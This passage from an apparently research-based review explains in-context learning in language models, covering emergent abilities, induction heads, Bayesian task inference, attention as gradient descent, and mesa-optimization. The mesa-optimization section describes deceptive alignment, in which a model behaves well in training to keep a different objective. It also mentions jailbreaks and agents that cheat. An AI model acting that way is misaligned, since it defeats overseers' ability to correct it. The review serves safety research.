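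*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that draws on both sides. It compares hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not, even when measured on a continuous score. The probability that a model learned the task rose gradually with size. A laboratory that trained one model at each size would see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on chance.

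However, Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand publicly available models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many model families could, though, hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others, and the evidence seems to support this.

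### Whether it is all in-context learning

Lu and colleagues (2023, published in 2024) doubted emergent abilities for a different reason. They suspected that researchers who tested with few-shot prompts were repeatedly measuring one ability, in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four families of models on 22 tasks and found that without examples the models did little better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and one on the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed separate reasoning skills. This is reassuring if true, because a model that can only follow the examples it is given shouldn't unexpectedly show a dangerous skill of its own.

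The experiment supports the first part of that claim better than the second. An ability that appears only when someone supplies examples is still available to anyone who supplies them, including people with bad intentions. Agents can also pick up examples from their own work or from other agents, as the cheating experiments showed. In-context learning is itself an ability that nobody trained for, so tracing other abilities back to it leaves fewer surprises but does not explain in-context learning itself.

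GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't fit the theory well either. With no examples, the full-size model got 34.2% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion model got under 10% even with examples. Newer reasoning models are a further problem, since they solve hard mathematics when asked without examples. Berti and colleagues think such models call the relevance of the 2023 findings into question. These models show that a model can have strong abilities that don't depend on examples in the prompt, and the reassuring conclusion depended on models not having such abilities. They don't prove that reasoning emerged unexpectedly, because developers now train for it directly.

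### What makes the ability appear and fade

In-context learning depends on the training data as well as model size. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied the role of the data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels in its weights or look back in the sequence for a matching character. To find out which it was doing, the researchers gave it new characters with labels chosen at random for each sequence, so that only looking back would work.

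The models learned to look back when the same character tended to appear several times in a sequence, and when there were many kinds of character, each rare. Ordinary text has both properties. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one news article and never again, so checking earlier in the article helps a model much more than memorizing the name. When some characters were common and others rare, in roughly the proportions of words in a language, a single model could both memorize characters and look back. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn to look back from the same data.

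In-context learning may depend more on varied training data than on human-written data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model pretrained by self-play, with no outside text, improved on six tests of in-context learning. A model trained on sequences from a fixed artificial grammar did well on the test that involved recalling earlier pairs, but only weakly on the other five.

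The ability can also disappear with further training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the character experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps, where the earlier work had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning appeared and then faded as the models came to rely on memorized labels, although using the earlier examples in each sequence would still have solved every training sequence. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the change could not be detected from it. Deeper models lost the ability too. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

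One reason in-context learning fades is that even rare items recur as training continues. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, showed mathematically that memorizing gets more accurate each time an item recurs, while looking back is limited by irrelevant material in the context, so with enough training memorizing can become more accurate. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A general method that works on any task is simpler than a store of all the tasks seen in training, so the model learns it first. The store predicts the training data better, and with more training this advantage outweighs its complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues used this trade-off to predict the outputs of small transformers throughout training almost perfectly,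 without looking at the weights.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning in their models competed with the strategy that eventually replaced it, but also benefited from it. That strategy was a hybrid that used memorized labels but still depended on the context. It shared parts of the network with in-context learning, which could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time.

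Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data, which they can eventually memorize, so it isn't enough to conclude that the largest language models will soon lose the ability to learn from examples. But a similar loss has been seen in a real language model. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 in languages such as Basque. The model lost almost all its in-context learning within 2,000 steps when the new data included no English, but kept over 94% of it when the data was 20% English. The two versions predicted Basque text equally well, yet their scores on tests of what they could do differed by up to seven percentage points.

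### Why a low score proves little

A model may be able to do more than it shows in a test with one prompt. Trying to bring out its best performance is called elicitation. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 34.2% with no examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with many, all with the same weights. A tester who tried only the plain instruction would have seen less than half the accuracy that the model reached with many examples.

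Breslow and colleagues describe the problem as one of proving a negative. Their chess result might mean that the chess model cannot learn from examples, or only that they had not found the right way to write the examples as chess moves. They treat a successful prompt as proof that a model has an ability, but a failed prompt as only weak evidence that it doesn't. This asymmetry is unhelpful for safety testers, who usually hope to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

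Developers have previously misjudged why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, later scored well above chance. The best technique also changes with size, as it did with written-out reasoning, so testers may reject a prompt on a small model that would work on a large one.

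The number of questions also matters. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about an even chance of failing every question on a 20-question test, and the tester would then report its ability as zero. Someone who can easily check the results, as a hacker often can, could let the same model try 100 times and would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. To avoid missing such an ability, testers can use more questions, allow repeated attempts and measure the probability the model assigns to correct answers, which may start to rise before the score does. They can also fine-tune the model on the task, which doesn't depend on finding the right prompt.

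### Forecasting particular abilities

Forecasters would like to know which abilities a model will have before it is trained. Du and colleagues' thresholds suggest that they could simply predict the model's loss and infer its abilities from that. But in the Llama experiments, two models with the same loss on new text had different abilities, so this method can fail. It probably works best within one family of models trained on similar data.

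Wu and Lo tried to explain why test scores can stay flat before jumping. They sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy ones got better, then worse, then better again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed. It jumped when both trends turned upwards. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the jump better than fitting a single curve. However, most of their tests were multiple-choice, and the method needs an existing test, so researchers cannot use it to predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

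Other researchers are trying to predict changes inside the network, such as when it will form induction heads, components that help it copy earlier patterns (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). Breslow and colleagues say that no theory yet predicts the model size at which in-context learning as a whole will appear or the kinds of data that will produce it. If the random seed matters as much in large models as it did in small ones, even a good theory could give only the odds that a particular training run will produce an ability, and developers would still have to test the finished model.

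## Whether the model runs a learning algorithm inside itself

A model's answers can show that examples help, but several computations could produce the same improvement. During the forward pass, the model might copy patterns from earlier in the prompt, work out which familiar task it is facing, or fit a small model of its own to the examples. Researchers have proposed each of these explanations. The last explanation is of most interest to people who worry about mesa-optimizers, because fitting a model to data is a form of optimization.

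Copying and fitting both rely on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: its query, key and value. To process a token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far to score how well they match. It then adds up the tokens' values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A layer contains many heads, and later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

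### Copying earlier patterns

In a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will probably write "sat" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes the model more likely to write it next. This also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases. Some of the same heads seemed to match items that were only similar, which would make them useful for much more than repetition.

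Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with a score:

score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

averaged over many texts. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a lower score means that the model gains more from the extra text. This differs from few-shot accuracy on a chosen task. The score covers anything in the text that helps prediction, such as a name or a writing style, so a model could improve its score by getting better at repeating names without getting any better at unscrambling words.

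Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their in-context learning ability. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the ability improved. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together, so something else that developed at the same time might explain both.

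*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from switching off the heads in larger, pretrained models. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights could then predict made-up token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it probably had some other way of using the context. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence, but the sequences were artificial and the largest model has less than 2% of GPT-3's weights.

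In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of how induction heads form. They found that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the training time needed for the heads to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Recognizing a familiar task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a mathematical version of task location. They assume that each pretraining document has a hidden "concept", such as a short biography in which a name leads to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

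p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model makes a prediction under each possible concept and averages the predictions, weighting each by how probable its concept is given the prompt. Take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose the only possible concepts are nationality and occupation, both are equally likely at first, and each example is four times as likely under nationality. After two examples the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of nationality, and after five they would be about 1,000 to 1. "Polish" therefore gets most of the probability, although the examples contain nothing about Curie.

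Prompts like this differ from the biographies the model was trained on, which don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still find the right concept if each example gives more information about the task than this mismatch obscures. Their proof, like the later one by Wies and colleagues, covers only tasks already in the pretraining data. The theory also doesn't explain why, in experiments on artificial text, larger models learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was the same.

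The formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a network computes it, so it could be right even if the network uses induction heads or some fitting procedure. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to practical language models. It also uses the account to explain activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its activations directly.

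### Fitting a model to the examples

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The rule is to double the number, so the answer is 6. A standard way to find this is to fit a linear model, y = wx, by gradient descent. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, measure the error over N examples as half the mean squared error:

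L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the sum is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10, so w rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each further step halves the remaining error:

| Steps | w | Answer for 3 | Shortfall from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
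| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

An attention layer can produce the same answers without storing w. Von Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out the usual step of turning the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each example's key is its input, and its value is its output. The query 3 has a score of 3 × 1 = 3 with the first example and 3 × 2 = 6 with the second. Multiplying each value by its score and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying this by η/N = 0.1 gives 3, the answer after one step of gradient descent.

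The layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the fitted line already accounts for, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and gets 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which brings the answer to 4.5. With enough layers, this method does better than simple copying, which always gives 4 because that is the output for 2, the closest input to 3.

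Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that makes attention carry out gradient descent. To see whether training finds such weights, they trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones worked out by hand. The layer's errors also matched those of gradient descent, even on unusually large inputs, where both did badly. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

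Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, independently constructed a transformer that performs gradient descent, although theirs needs several layers for each step. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm trained transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. Newton's method, the best-known example, would reach the correct weight of 2 in one step here.

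### Whether real language models do the same

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do it. The networks in the earlier experiments trained only on rows of example pairs, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-made weights are also unrealistic. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the numbers in the matrices that produce queries and keys would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. The factor of 0.1 in the worked example also depends on the number of examples, and it isn't clear how a layer would get that number.

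Another objection is that language models often give different answers when the order of the examples changes. Gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples, so swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) makes no difference. Shen and colleagues found language models more sensitive to order than even variants of gradient descent that can depend on it.

Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten tokens the model then rated most likely. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than fine-tuning on the examples instead. This is good evidence that prompting and fine-tuning have different effects. It is weaker evidence against a small inner model somewhere in the network, because they could test only a few likely places for one. They conclude that the question is open.

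von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, dealt with part of the objection about training. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers, which a hidden rule had generated from earlier ones. Every sequence had a new rule, so the models had to infer it as they went along and could not memorize it. A single linear attention layer learned almost exactly one step of gradient descent, and the errors of standard transformers with up to seven attention layers closely matched those of a faster gradient-based method. The early layers joined each item to the one before it, as the earlier head in an induction pair does. Copying and fitting may therefore be parts of one process, in which copying assembles the examples and later layers fit them. But the sequences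 were much simpler than language, so the experiment doesn't settle what a language model does.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revised in 2026, found a more general connection that doesn't require linear attention. In a transformer, the output of attention goes to a further layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Let A(C, x) be the output of attention for a token x with the context C, and A(x) the output without it. Removing the context makes no difference to the result if W changes by

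ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose W is 4 and attention outputs 3 with the context and 2 without it. With the context, the result is 4 × 3 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2, which raises W to 6, and without the context the result is then 6 × 2 = 12. So a prompt can have the same effect on a token as a small change to the weights, even though the weights stay fixed.

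The equation is exact, but it shows less about learning than the paper's title suggests. It holds even for prompts with no examples and for untrained networks with random weights. The network doesn't compute ΔW, and each new token x requires a different one. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can be written in that form. Better evidence of learning comes from their transformers trained on linear regression, where the implied changes closely resembled those from fine-tuning on the same examples. All of their experiments used linear regression, so they don't answer Shen's question about language models.

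The clearest findings about pretrained language models concern narrower mechanisms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) describes two of them. Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which triggers the model to perform it. Halawi and colleagues found "false induction heads", which copy wrong labels from the examples. The compact task representations fit task location better than gradient descent, though one network could use both.

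### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A system that gets good results without this search isn't an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that.

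The training process is the base optimizer. It searches for weights that do well on a base objective, such as predicting text accurately. If the trained model also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues saw two dangers. A model might run a powerful search that nobody intended, and its objective might match the base objective only in training. They imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things instead, and then navigate skilfully to the wrong place once the doors were blue. A more serious possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective behaves well during training so that training won't change that objective.

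In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named meta-learning as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers, which made GPT-3's in-context learning an obvious candidate a year later. The argument is that pretraining is a base optimizer, and that a model which fits the examples in its prompt is searching for parameters that reduce an error. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because those algorithms search in this way, so a network that had learned one would be a mesa-optimizer, with the error as its mesa-objective.

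The worked example shows a weakness in this argument. The attention layer multiplies and adds a few numbers, but it never calculates L(w) or compares values of w. It is debatable whether this counts as a search or whether the layer represents an objective at all. A stack of layers that repeatedly improves the same fit comes closer to the definition. Induction heads that only copy, or heads that identify a familiar task, probably don't meet it.

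### Learning algorithms nobody planned

The debate began before anyone had looked for gradient descent inside transformers. Matthew Botvinick, whom Branwen quoted in 2020, believed that learning algorithms could emerge without anyone planning them. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) had proposed that something similar happens in the brain, where the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to act as a learning system of its own. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* called the idea "extremely basic RL [reinforcement learning] theory". The experiments used problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An agent can do well only by trying the machines and then using the one that paid best, so training naturally produces an agent that responds to what it has seen.

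The 2020 disagreement between Branwen and nostalgebraist was partly about this question, since locating a familiar task requires much less of the inner process than learning a new one. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that in-context learning would be an obvious way for hidden optimization to occur in the future, whether or not it already did.

Von Oswald and colleagues used the word "mesa-optimizer" for the algorithm they found in 2023 to emphasize that it came from training and was not built into the network. They called it "a concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues had described, and said more work was needed outside controlled settings like theirs.

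The main reply is that an algorithm fitting data in a prompt is not an agent pursuing goals in the world. The algorithm in these experiments adjusts a small linear model and uses it to predict numbers. It doesn't make plans, has no information about its own training, and starts over with each sequence. Its objective does not extend to the real world, unlike those of the optimizers that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues.

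The reply is convincing for the toy models, but the result still shows that training can produce inner optimization that nobody designed. Training rewarded only accurate predictions, and a fitting algorithm emerged because fitting each sequence was a good way to predict it. The commenter's point about slot machines makes this less surprising, though nobody could have used it to predict which algorithm would emerge.

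The experiment produced a harmless mismatch like the one in the maze. When the researchers gave the trained models pairs of inputs and outputs, the models treated every two neighbouring items as an example, including an output and the unrelated input after it. This worked in training, where each item helped to predict the next, but it made the models' answers to the regression problems worse. The algorithm still fitted the data efficiently, but some of the data was wrong for the new task.

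### Why it is on the list of safety challenges

Anwar and colleagues put in-context learning first among the scientific questions they consider foundational for safety. They argue that if developers don't know how a model learns from its context, they can't predict how a prompt will change its behaviour after release, or whether a prompt could give it dangerous abilities or get around its safeguards. This concern applies whether or not in-context learning is mesa-optimization.

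They find gaps in both of the main explanations. Theories that the model recognizes familiar tasks explain learning from examples, but not learning from feedback during a conversation or learning several tasks in a row. Research on mesa-optimization has not settled whether training on language produces it or which inner objectives are possible.

Anwar and colleagues also ask whether there is any limit to what a prompt can make a model do. Petrov and colleagues proved that a fairly small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. If this were true of real models, safety training could never rule out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. But the proof requires specially made weights and unrealistically long prompts, so its practical importance is uncertain.

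Among other things, Anwar and colleagues want better ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other kinds of in-context learning, and test problems that are closer to real language. They also suggest finding ways to control how strongly a model learns from its context. Training on instructions already has some effect on this, as the reversed-label tests on PaLM showed. But learning from context also lets people give a model new tasks without retraining it, so weakening this ability would make the model less useful.
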